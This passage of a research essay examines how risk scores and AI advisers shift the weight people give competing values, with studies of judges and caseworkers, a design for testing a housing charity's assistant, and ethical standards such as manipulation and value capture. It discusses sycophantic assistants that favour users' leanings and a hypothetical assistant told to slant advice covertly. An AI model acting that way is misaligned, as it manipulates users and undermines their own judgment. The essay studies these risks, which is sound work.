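If judges decide first and then look for support, a score changes the reasons they give more than the priorities they act on. But even judges with fixed priorities will find a high score harder to ignore than a low one. The judges told Esthappan that they feared the consequences of releasing someone who went on to hurt another person, and they faced no comparable scrutiny for detaining someone with a low score. Fear of blame would look like extra weight on safety in court records, as it can in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

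Time pressure also weakens a judge's independence. Judge Brown liked to find out why a score was high before accepting it, but relied on scores most when there was no time to read the file. Court staff most often said these hearings lasted five minutes. In hearings that short, judges may give little attention to considerations the score leaves out, even ones they think are important. The interviews make this plausible but can't confirm it, because they record how judges describe their decisions, not what they believed about each defendant's risk.

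### Caseworkers who had already decided

Child welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, met in teams to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and spent about 12 minutes on each report. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were to discuss the case and reach a view before looking at the score.

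Caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with their view. If it was also very high or very low, they welcomed it and moved on. Scores in the middle frustrated them, because they still had to decide whether to investigate. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, but nobody discussed it. One team took a score of 8 to mean that they were right to be unsure, although it meant the chance of removal was below 5%. The caseworkers were judging the number by its place between 1 and 20, much as students in a study by Hsee and colleagues judged an exam score once they knew the lowest and highest marks.

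When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for what was wrong with it. They mainly complained that it relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, and missed the context. They were sometimes right about the missing context, because the tool used 460 pieces of information from official records but nothing from the current report, such as a fresh injury or a recent divorce. Caseworkers also considered whether the person making the report was trustworthy and whether the family was already getting help. In one case, they declined to investigate suspected neglect despite a score of 19, noting that the boy didn't seem malnourished, had soap and had eventually got home from school.

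Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that a score changed. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse because it lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about dropping a report of sexual abuse, and the team asked colleagues to add it to an investigation already under way. Either team might have come to think abuse was more likely, or become less willing to risk missing it. Unlike court data, the transcripts include the reasons people gave aloud, but nobody estimated the probability of abuse both before and after seeing the score.

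Scores and decisions were not significantly related across the reports. The estimate is imprecise, though, and a score ten points higher could still have raised the odds of an investigation by up to about 80%. The result also suggests that the caseworkers' own judgments had little in common with the tool's scores, which is understandable because the caseworkers were assessing a new allegation, while the tool scored a family's history.

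### How far discretion protects priorities

Professionals may be better able than ordinary users of an advice tool to resist a score. They have handled many similar cases and can name what the score leaves out. Under their rules and traditions, other considerations count whatever the score. In Douglas County, they also had to form a view and defend it to colleagues before they saw the score. The Virginia judges' mercy towards the young, the caseworkers' attention to context and the fading influence of the tick box all fit this account.

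The caseworkers' resistance is weaker evidence of stable priorities than it looks. People who dismiss a score don't change their beliefs or priorities in response to it, so their behaviour can't show whether trusting it would change their priorities. A better test would study people who accept that the score is accurate and still have to balance risk against something else. The Virginia judges come closer to that, because the tool did affect their sentences.

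Larger studies of child welfare show that caseworkers respond to scores, though usually only slightly. Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts come from a randomised trial that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported in 2025. Caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the scores may have made caseworkers more worried about missing a child in danger. That would mean they gave more weight to avoiding this mistake, relative to avoiding an unnecessary investigation. But they would also have investigated more if the scores had only raised their estimate of the danger to those children.

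*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each person in each report. Teams with access to the score were less likely to pursue low-risk reports, and they moved some of the cases they did pursue to a less intrusive type of inquiry. The study found no such effect for high-risk reports, and the changes faded over time. Because access to the score led the county to investigate fewer families, the results suggest that seeing a risk score does not generally make caseworkers more cautious.

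Haim and Vaithianathan also describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) in a similar setting, in which access to a risk score reduced hospital-reported injuries and narrowed racial and economic gaps in intervention. The drop in injuries suggests that the score gave caseworkers accurate information about which children were in danger. None of these results shows whether caseworkers also changed how much danger they would tolerate before intervening in a family.

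## Designing a test of an AI assistant

Someone testing an AI assistant can record what people believe as well as what they decide, unlike someone who works from court or agency files. Suppose a housing charity wants to offer its clients an assistant that helps them decide whether to move to a cheaper home. The charity's staff worry that the assistant will lead clients to give more weight to rent and less to community ties.

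### List the values first

The testers should write down what is at stake in the decision before they read any of the assistant's replies. Otherwise, they will find it hard to notice considerations that the replies leave out. One person's list isn't enough, since the business students in the study by Bond and colleagues thought of fewer than half of their own objectives on average. The testers can ask clients, relatives and housing advisers separately what is at stake and merge the answers.

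The testers then choose an attribute and a range for each value. Rent might run from $900 to $1,300 a month. For community ties, they could use the number of close friends and relatives within a 15-minute walk, from one to five. Values with no good attribute, such as feeling at home, should stay on the list because the testers can still count how often the assistant mentions them.

The testers should also record which attribute they expect to gain weight and the smallest change that would matter. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did this for a choice experiment on hiring systems. Their plan, posted before they examined the data, treated changes of up to five percentage points in an attribute's effect as negligible.

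### Audit the replies

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offers a good model for an audit. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote a codebook of 201 considerations for their 30 decisions and noted which choice each one favoured. A language model then marked which considerations the assistant had raised in each of 10,019 conversations and could add any the codebook had missed. Its ratings correlated highly with those of human raters who read a random subset of the conversations.

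The researchers also wrote 60 standard opening messages, one for each way a user might lean on each decision, and sent them to 102 other models. First replies are useful for comparing assistants because nothing the user says later affects them. In its first reply, the ordinary assistant was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it suited the user's leaning. Over whole conversations, the difference was 29 points. Where first replies supported the user more, conversations did less to bring opposing users' choices closer together. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that auditing first replies can help predict effects on decisions.

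The charity's testers could write opening messages as clients who want to move, want to stay or can't decide, and send each one many times because replies vary. A hypothetical audit of 100 replies might look like this.

| Consideration | Replies that raise it | Usual position | Average length | Replies that give it in figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent and moving costs | 100 | First | 85 words | 96 |
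| Travel to work | 88 | Second | 40 words | 81 |
| Friends and relatives nearby | 71 | Fourth | 18 words | 3 |
| Feeling at home | 12 | Last | 9 words | 0 |

The testers should record support and caution separately, because a single scale from "against" to "for" would give the same middle score to a reply that expressed both and a reply that expressed neither. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, used separate codes for patients' conversations with an AI. For each treatment or test discussed, the researchers coded whether the AI recommended it and whether the AI raised any caution against it.

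A second coder should check part of the sample. Maier and colleagues had a research assistant grade a tenth of their transcripts independently of a language model. They dropped five codebook items because Cohen's kappa was below 0.60. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Percentage agreement can mislead when a consideration is rare. Two coders who each tick "feeling at home" for a random 5% of replies will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero.

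The audit shows what users read, but not how it affects them. The testers might predict from the table above that users will give more weight to rent relative to having friends nearby.

### Choose the comparison groups

The testers can assign participants at random to four groups.

| Group | What participants get |
|---|---|
| No advice | A description of the decision, and as much time as the other groups to write their own notes |
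| Plain facts | Every fact in the assistant's reply, as a list in random order with every attribute in figures |
| Advice | The assistant's reply, with rent in figures and friends nearby in words |
| Swapped advice | The same reply, with friends nearby in figures and rent in words |

Comparing the advice group with the no-advice group gives the overall effect of the reply. Comparing it with the plain-facts group shows how much of that effect comes from presentation, because both groups have the same facts. If the advice and swapped-advice groups differ, the numbers cause at least part of the effect. If those two groups match but both differ from the plain-facts group, the cause is more likely to be order, length or wording. Both versions of the advice need a key that defines each word, such as "cheap" for $900, or one group will have more exact information than the other.

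This comparison requires a fixed reply, since no two live conversations are the same. Testers can use fixed replies to find what causes an effect, then compare live conversations against a no-advice control to see how large the effect is in ordinary use.

Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant make some decisions alone and some after a conversation. This makes estimates more precise, but advice on one decision may influence a later one that the participant is supposed to make unaided. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) warns that researchers must still deal with such carryover despite the extra precision. Value drift is a form of carryover, so a test for it should assign each participant to only one group.

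### Measure beliefs separately

Within each group, the testers should randomly assign some participants to answer questions about the facts instead of making choices, because asking people about a fact can draw more of their attention to it. The questions could include how quickly rents will rise, or how often someone would see a friend who lives 40 minutes away.

Participants will see the rent and the number of friends nearby for every home in the later choices, so advice can't change what they believe about those facts. But it can change what they expect those facts to lead to. For example, someone who comes to believe that most friendships survive a move may give less weight to having friends nearby without caring less about friendship. If the groups differ in such a belief, the testers can repeat the comparison, describing each home by how often the person would see their friends.

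### Infer weights from choices

The remaining participants would take part in a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary the attributes of the options at random and infer the weight people give each attribute from their choices. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 1,919 job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems that varied on six attributes. The charity's participants would choose between pairs of invented homes that the assistant had never discussed.

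Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, describes free software for running such experiments. It allows at most six attributes, because people tire quickly beyond that. Brauner notes that the usual table makes options easy to compare but may lead people to focus on one or two attributes and ignore the rest. The table itself can therefore affect the weights being measured, so every group should see the same tables, with every attribute given as a number and the rows in random order. The software can also have a language model describe each option in a short prose passage. This may be closer to real life, but the model could emphasise some attributes over others, which is the problem the charity is testing for.

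The standard way to analyse the choices is a *logit model*. For two attributes, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−V), where V = b₁ × (A's advantage on cost) + b₂ × (A's advantage on ties)

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly a one-point difference on each attribute affects the choice. Suppose one point of cost is $200 a month and one point of community ties is two friends nearby. Option A is better by 1 point on cost and worse by 1.5 points on ties, so it saves $200 a month but leaves the person with three fewer friends nearby.

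| Group | Cost coefficient | Ties coefficient | V | Choose A | Value of one friend nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 40% | $100 a month |
| Advice that changes priorities | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 57% | $50 a month |
| Advice that only makes choices more consistent | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 35% | $100 a month |

### Why coefficients can mislead

In both advice groups in the table, the cost coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1.2. In the last row, the ties coefficient rises by the same factor, so people would still give up $100 a month for each friend nearby. They are more reliably choosing the option they prefer, perhaps because the advice helped them concentrate. A tester who looked only at the cost coefficient would wrongly conclude that both kinds of advice had made cost more important.

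Green and Chen's pretrial results were hard to interpret for the same reason. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) explains that a factor that multiplies every coefficient cancels out when the tester divides one coefficient by another, but a change in sensitivity to a single attribute doesn't. The testers should therefore compare ratios between groups. Here the ratio of the ties coefficient to the cost coefficient is 1 without advice, 0.5 after advice that changes priorities and 1 after advice that only improves consistency.

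The percentages can also be misleading, since Option A loses five points in the last row although nobody's priorities have changed. A group's choices move further from an even split when people become more consistent, and closer to it when they become more confused. With coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, 45% would choose A. In this model, a change in consistency alone can't turn a minority into a majority, so the rise to 57% must involve a change in weights.

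The ratio doesn't show whether people now care more about rent or less about having friends nearby. The size of the coefficients doesn't show this either, because they also grow when choices become more consistent, so 1.2 and 0.6 reflect the same priorities as 0.8 and 0.4. It helps to include other attributes, such as travel time and floor space. If rent has gained weight relative to those as well as to friends nearby, the simplest explanation is that people care more about rent.

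Ratios are less precise than they may look. If r is b₂/b₁, its approximate variance is

Var(r) = [Var(b₂) − 2r × Cov(b₁, b₂) + r² × Var(b₁)] / b₁²

If every coefficient in the table has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are unrelated, the fall in the value of having a friend nearby, from $100 to $50, has a 95% confidence interval from about $11 to $89. Hess shows that testers can get the same estimates and standard errors by rewriting the model so that the ratio is itself a coefficient, as long as the model doesn't let weights vary randomly between people. The ratio becomes unstable if its denominator is close to zero, so the denominator should be the coefficient for an attribute nearly everyone cares about.

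Many conjoint studies report a simpler measure, the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one level of an attribute replaces another. In the study of hiring systems, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance of choosing a system by 28.5 percentage points, and involving a human in the decision raised it by 27.2. The two changes affected the choice about equally, but Wang and colleagues warn that differences between such effects are not trade-off rates.

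### When people contradict themselves

People often give different answers to the same conjoint question. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published political studies with new participants and asked each person's first question again at the end. On average, people gave the same answer 77% of the time, with a range of 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

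If τ is the chance that an answer doesn't match the person's real preference, and errors on the two occasions are independent, then

share of repeated answers that agree = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If people who answer the same question twice give the same answer 77% of the time, about 13% of answers are wrong. Wrong answers shrink every average effect, multiplying it by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the share of wrong answers. Here the multiplier is about 0.73. This matters most when testers compare groups whose answers differ in reliability. Suppose cheaper rent actually raises the chance of choosing a home by 32 points without advice and by 30 points with it. If agreement is 73% in the no-advice group and 81% in the advice group, the testers will observe effects of about 22 and 24 points. They could then conclude that advice made rent matter more, although it made rent matter slightly less.

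Researchers can correct for this by repeating one question in every group, calculating the error rate τ for each group and dividing the observed effects by 1 − 2τ. This method assumes that errors are about as common in hard choices as in easy ones, and Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability varied with the options people saw. Under the logit model, by contrast, people contradict themselves more often when two options are nearly equal. A change in weights is more convincing if it appears under both methods.

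Days or weeks later, all the groups should make a new set of choices without the assistant. If their trade-off rates still differ, the change has lasted beyond the advised decision. To find out whether the change grows with repeated use, the testers could have some participants use the assistant for one decision and others for ten. The no-advice group has to return because people's answers change even without advice. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after about a week, 79.5% of the conjoint answers were the same, compared with 87% to 97% for ordinary questions about party and policy. A person's choice of a different home in the second round is therefore weak evidence of drift, so the testers should compare the groups' trade-off rates instead.

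### How many people to recruit

Brauner's software suggests a sample size using a rule of thumb by Orme, usually written as

n ≥ 500c / (ta)

Here c is the largest number of levels on any attribute, t is the number of choices each person makes and a is the number of options in each choice. With three levels, eight choices and two options, the rule gives 94 people. That may be enough to estimate the weights in one group but is too few to detect most differences between groups.

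The logit model gives a rough guide to how many participants the test needs. Suppose rent and ties each have three levels one point apart, each participant makes eight choices, and both coefficients are 0.8 without advice. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the trade-off rate, the testers would need approximately these numbers of participants.

| Change in the trade-off rate | People making choices in each group |
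|---|---|
| Doubles or halves | 55 |
| 20% | 700 |
| 10% | 2,500 |

These numbers are minimums, because people differ in their weights and extra attributes make the estimates less precise. The testers also need people for the questions about beliefs, and some participants will not return for the second round. The halving in the worked example moved choices by 17 points, close to the 18.6-point shift in Chang and colleagues' hotel experiment. A small study could therefore detect an immediate effect of that size, but it would probably miss the effect that remains after two weeks.

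To show that advice didn't change people's priorities, the testers need an *equivalence test*, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues used one. They set a bound in advance and called a change negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval fell inside the bound. With a bound of 20% on the trade-off rate, the charity would need about 750 people in each group.

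### Attributes left out of the design

Participants may make assumptions about attributes that the design omits. Suppose the invented homes say nothing about crime, and participants assume that cheap homes are in less safe areas. They will then be more reluctant to choose cheap homes, which lowers the coefficient on rent. If the assistant says that the cheaper areas are just as safe, the coefficient will rise in the advice group. This will look like an increase in the weight participants give to rent, although only their belief about crime has changed.

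To check whether participants infer a missing attribute from the ones they see, testers can ask some of them to guess it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) used this approach with descriptions of political candidates that left out their party. If guesses about crime depend on the rent, for example, the descriptions should state the crime rate.

Other failures leave signs of their own.

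| What went wrong | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| Only consistency changed | Every coefficient differs between groups by about the same factor |
| The advice changed beliefs | People in different groups give different estimates of the facts |
| Extra thinking changed the weights, not the advice | People who wrote their own notes differ as much from a group that did neither |
| Participants ignored an attribute | Its coefficient is near zero, although clients put it high on the list of values |
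| Earlier choices affected later ones | An attribute has a different effect in the first few choices than in the last few |
| Different kinds of people dropped out of each group | Among those who returned, the groups' first-round ratios differ from the ones for everybody |
| The sample was too small | The confidence interval includes both no change and a change large enough to matter |

### What real conversations can add

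Researchers choose the dilemmas that participants discuss in an experiment, while records of real conversations show what people ask about and how assistants reply. When Anthropic classified conversations in which people sought personal guidance, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Testers could choose dilemmas to match this mix of topics. In 22% of these conversations, people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from family or professionals, so a comparison group that gets advice from a person may be more realistic than one that gets none.

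Several studies in 2026 coded how much of a decision users hand over to an assistant. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated how far each user delegated moral judgments to the assistant, on a four-level scale. The lowest rating, "none", meant that the assistant offered several perspectives and helped users clarify their own values. "Moderate" meant that users regularly treated the assistant as the judge of right and wrong, and "severe" meant that they did so systematically. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all users asked for verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back. The assistant most often judged someone's character.

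This coding captures a different kind of influence from reweighting. The neutral conversations in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues would probably have been rated "none", yet people's reported priorities shifted. A low rate of delegated judgments is therefore little evidence that an assistant doesn't change the weight people give to competing values.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who had actually adopted judgments at odds with their own values, and found none. They warn against concluding much from this, because their method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret or recognised the harm in the same conversation. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "none" and "mild" would count as a match.

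*From Information to Delegation* (2026) codes financial conversations in the United States and India by topic, purpose and how much authority over the decision the user gives the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found that people led the work in 72% of 250,000 Claude conversations. Of the conversations the researchers could assess, 56% involved consequential tasks. Leading a conversation doesn't prevent the AI's advice from changing how a user weighs competing values, since a user who asks every question may still rely on the one attribute that the assistant gives as a number.

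Researchers outside the AI companies often can't check such coding against the conversations. According to Anthropic, researchers in the programme that supplied those 250,000 conversations write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researchers see only the totals. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The researchers tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on the Claude data. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes one alternative, the AI Observatory, which combines seven datasets of conversations that users agreed to share.

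Even when researchers can read a transcript, it seldom shows what the user decided. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 exchanges about buying something. Only 18 included another message from the user about the same purchase after the advice. Across the 47 follow-up messages, no user explicitly said that they had bought the product, decided to buy it or given up on the idea.

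Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. A developer could also invite them to take part in a short conjoint experiment a few weeks later. But people who ask an assistant about moving home may already differ from those who don't, so the developer would need to randomly vary the assistant's replies to learn whether the advice had changed anyone's priorities.

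## Deciding whether a change of weights is objectionable

A test like the housing charity's can show that advice changed a trade-off rate, but not that the change was bad. People also change their priorities after talking to a friend or having a child, and few would call that damage. An investigator needs a standard for judging a shift before objecting to it, and plausible standards often lead to different conclusions.

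Two hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In both, the weights change but everyone's beliefs stay the same. In the private case, a reply that dwells on pay reduces the annual pay the job seeker would give up for a free evening hour a week from $2,000 to $1,333, so they take Job A. In the public case, an official who approves home improvement loans used to treat a default as half as bad as refusing a sound borrower. Under the cost formula, the official would refuse anyone whose chance of default looked higher than 67%. After the agency introduces a risk score, the official treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and the cut-off falls to 50%. Green and Chen's loan results suggest a shift of roughly this size.

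### Were there any weights to distort?

The complaint assumes that people had weights before they got the advice. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments suggesting that they often didn't. In one, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, such as an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. People split about evenly when they chose between these two. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the amounts at stake when they set a price, because a price is itself an amount of money, and more weight to the odds when they choose.

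Another experiment showed the same instability in a trade-off between lives and money. Given two road safety programmes, 67% of participants chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

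Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, including in decisions about jobs and careers. On that view, the person with two offers had no true price for an evening hour. One way of thinking about the offers produced $2,000, and the assistant's reply produced $1,333. A plain list of facts would have produced a different figure, because a list also gives more weight to whatever is easy to compare in it.

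Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in people's preferences while they were deciding had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people build preferences to serve the decision at hand. If so, a temporary shift after a chat with an assistant may be an ordinary part of making a decision.

### No neutral way to show the options

Sunstein argues that showing people all the options side by side does not necessarily solve the problem, even though it gives them more information. Judging one option alone can lead people to ignore whatever is hard to evaluate, but comparing options can lead them to give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect their lives. In one of his examples, one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor crime, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean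 record. People rate the second candidate higher when they see each alone and the first higher when they see both, and neither ranking is obviously right.

Sellers can exploit both formats. Sunstein describes how, when people will judge a product alone, its seller can stress a good feature that anyone can evaluate and describe a weak one in terms that few understand. When people will compare products, the seller needs an easily seen advantage on a feature that sounds important, whether or not it matters in use.

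Sunstein thinks the better format depends on the purpose of the decision, such as improving consumers' welfare or preventing discrimination. For the job seeker, the purpose is a life they will be glad to lead. They will live with only one of the jobs, without the other salary beside it, so a comparison table may exaggerate the importance of the $12,000. But someone who looks at Job A alone may not realise that six free evening hours a week is few. For the official, the loan programme sets the purpose, and the official's feelings about each applicant matter much less. Sunstein thinks comparison is often better in law and policy, and that judging each option against the whole range of possibilities would be better still where feasible.

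### What the objection leaves standing

Slovic makes the claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, but people have more settled weights for some other choices. Two teams of economists eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Experience can also settle people's weights outside the laboratory. Someone who has twice turned down a pay rise to keep their evenings has a priority that advice could distort, whereas someone choosing a first job may not have one yet.

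People can also construct preferences well or badly. Slovic cites an argument that those who help others work out what they value are more like architects than archaeologists, "working to build a defensible expression of value". Architects are responsible for what they build, and the philosopher Douglas MacLean draws a similar lesson for doctors, who can't just hand over the facts and leave the decision to the patient if their way of explaining the facts helps to form the patient's preferences. MacLean wants doctors to help form those preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, though he offers no simple rules for doing so. The same demand makes sense for an AI adviser's developers.

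An investigator can tell that one presentation is unusual without knowing a person's true weights. If nine accurate ways of presenting the two jobs lead people to value an evening hour at around $2,000, and a tenth leads them to value it at $1,333, the tenth needs a justification. The other nine could share a bias, so the difference is only a reason to look more closely.

Finally, a decision can last longer than the weights that led to it. If the person goes back to valuing an hour at $2,000 by the following week, they will spend years in a job they would have refused under their usual weights. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues say of their own result that a brief shift still matters if it happens at the time of the decision.

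### Would the person stand by the new rate?

The most natural standard for a private choice is whether the person would endorse the shift after thinking about it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe autonomy partly as deciding for reasons that one recognises and endorses as one's own. On their account, people needn't examine every motive, but they must be able to.

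An investigator could show the job seeker two replies containing the same facts, along with the price people tend to put on an evening hour after reading each, and ask which price the job seeker stands by. Someone who says "I'd never sell my evenings for $1,333" has a real complaint. The investigator shouldn't reveal which reply the person originally read, since people may reject a change merely because they dislike having been influenced.

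Approval is harder to interpret, because the influence may have produced it. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) describes an exchange about this between Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is the cheapest and least comprehensive one. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, her default is a more generous plan, and she likes that one too. Mary is better off by her own judgment in both worlds, so that standard doesn't help anyone choose the default.

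The answer can also depend on when the person looks back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports the course of events when they look back with the preferences they have at the end. A week after choosing Job A, the person may regret the lost evenings. Three years later, they may be glad they took it, partly because the job has changed what they want.

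If people changed their weights because they had learned more about the options, that would justify trusting their later view. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when values themselves change through drift or personal transformation, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Judging those changes requires a separate account of which ones are legitimate, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats that as an open question. Until someone answers it, a person's rejection of the new weights is better evidence of whether the change is objectionable than their approval, which may only be a result of the AI's influence.

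In the public case, the official's endorsement of the change does very little to settle whether it is objectionable. The official might compare the two cut-offs and sincerely say, "I was too soft before." But an applicant with a 55% chance of default, whom the old cut-off would have let through, could reasonably ask why the official's opinion should decide the matter.

### When hidden influence is manipulation

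Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Persuasion and coercion are open, so neither counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues say a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, but a nutrition label isn't, because it encourages people to stop and think.

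Susser and colleagues argue that the harm of manipulation lies in how the person decides, whatever the outcome. Even someone manipulated into a better life loses part of their understanding of why they live that way. Susser and colleagues don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong, since a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm. But if Job A turns out to suit the person, that would not by itself remove the objection.

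The reply about the two jobs meets part of this definition. The person would probably need to see a differently written reply to discover the influence, and relying on whatever is easy to compare is a vulnerability. But the effect may have been unintended. If a recruitment site that earns commission on salaries had instructed its assistant to give pay in figures and keep family time vague, the same reply would be manipulation. A test on users can't distinguish these situations, so the investigator would have to look at the assistant's instructions, or at who benefits from the slant and what they knew.

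An accidental slant can also become close to a policy if the developer's audit finds it and the company keeps it because users rate those replies more highly. The company still hasn't set out to make anyone give pay more weight. But it now knows about the influence and has chosen to leave users unaware of it, which seems worse than the original oversight.

The standard fits the public case poorly. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment may not have noticed the score's influence, but there is no sign that anyone intended it. More importantly, the standard concerns harm to the official's decision-making, while the person who loses the loan is an applicant whose own decisions nobody influenced.

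### When a simple measure takes over

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they hadn't reached their daily step counts. Their fitness trackers counted steps, but they had no similar measure of art or friendship. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more.

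*Value capture* happens when someone has rich or still unformed values, their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without their adapting it. It still counts as value capture if the person agrees to it. Nguyen's main objection is that people live better when they adjust their values in response to experience, and they can't adjust a measure that an institution has standardised for its own use. But a ready-made value saves effort and is easy to explain to others, so Nguyen doesn't claim that capture is always wrong.

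A single reply about two jobs falls well short of value capture. The person may be using the monthly surplus as a rough guide, which Nguyen explicitly allows as long as they keep checking it against what they care about. It would be value capture if, after a year of asking the assistant about jobs, holidays and whether to visit their parents, they judged every option by the money left over. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen names both technology and institutions as sources of such simplified values.

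Capture can also occur without any change in what people say they value. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, an academic still describes their aim as understanding, but judges whether a paper succeeded by counting citations. The job seeker could likewise keep ranking family first in every questionnaire while basing each choice on the surplus. Investigators who apply this standard therefore have a reason to study choices as well as stated values.

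A risk score resembles Nguyen's examples more closely. An institution supplies the number, and the official can't change the formula. Nguyen recommends that individuals adapt values to their own personality and circumstances, but an official shouldn't do this, because applicants would then face a different balance of values depending on who handled their form. Nguyen accepts that some values are best set on a large scale and others locally or individually, and calls this *value federalism*. By that reasoning, the greater danger is that the whole agency will be captured. It might start to judge itself by its default rate, because it has good figures for that, and lose sight of whether its loans help poor households repair their homes, for which it has no figures.

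### Who may set the balance

For public decisions, the strongest objection is that AI advice can change policy without democratic debate or oversight. Green and Chen argue that officials effectively determine policy by how they balance competing aims in individual cases, such as limiting defaults and helping low-income applicants. A tool that systematically changes that balance therefore changes public policy.

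A change of weights can affect many people. If officials behaved like the participants in Green and Chen's loan simulation, a programme with 10,000 applicants would refuse about 830 more people than it would if AI advice had only improved the officials' predictions, even though nobody had voted for a stricter programme.

Green and Chen note that supporters of risk scores often cite officials' discretion as a safeguard, because a person still makes the final decision. Discretion protects applicants from a score that is wrong about them, but it gives less protection against a change of weights, because the score has changed how officials use their discretion. The objection applies even if the official endorses the new cut-off and nobody meant to influence anyone.

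Judging whether a change of weights is objectionable requires some idea of the authorised balance. Statutes seldom specify how many defaults are worth accepting to help one more family, and officials disagreed about this before they had any software. An investigator can look at the programme's stated aims, written guidance and past decisions, but these may support a range of cut-offs. If the range is 45% to 70%, the complaint about a fall from 67% to 50% is weaker because both figures are within it. An agency could also decide openly that defaults should count for more and introduce the score for that reason. People might still think the policy harsh, but they would know who was responsible for it.

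In the private case, the job seeker should judge whether the change is objectionable. *Behavioral welfare economics* argues for humility about other people's welfare and for respecting their choices as a working presumption. So if the job seeker would stand by $1,333, an investigator who prefers more free evenings has no authority to overrule them. The private case therefore depends on endorsement, despite its difficulties as a test, while the public case depends mainly on what the law and the agency have decided.

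### One adviser for millions of people

A shift that seems harmless in one conversation may matter if millions of people have the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 human careers advisers each shift the value their clients put on an evening hour, some upwards and some downwards, typically by $500. If these shifts are independent and centred on zero, they largely cancel, and the average shift will typically be within about $16 of zero. A single assistant that advised all the same clients and lowered the value by $100 for each of them would lower the average by $100.

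Few of those clients would have reason to complain, because $100 changes the decision only for people who were already nearly indifferent. Together, these changes could still affect people who never used the assistant. If many workers accept a little less pay for each evening they give up, employers can pay everyone less for long hours.

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives this worry some support, since all three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, at least briefly. But the participants did not become detectably more alike, so a researcher who checked only whether AI made people more similar would have missed the shift.

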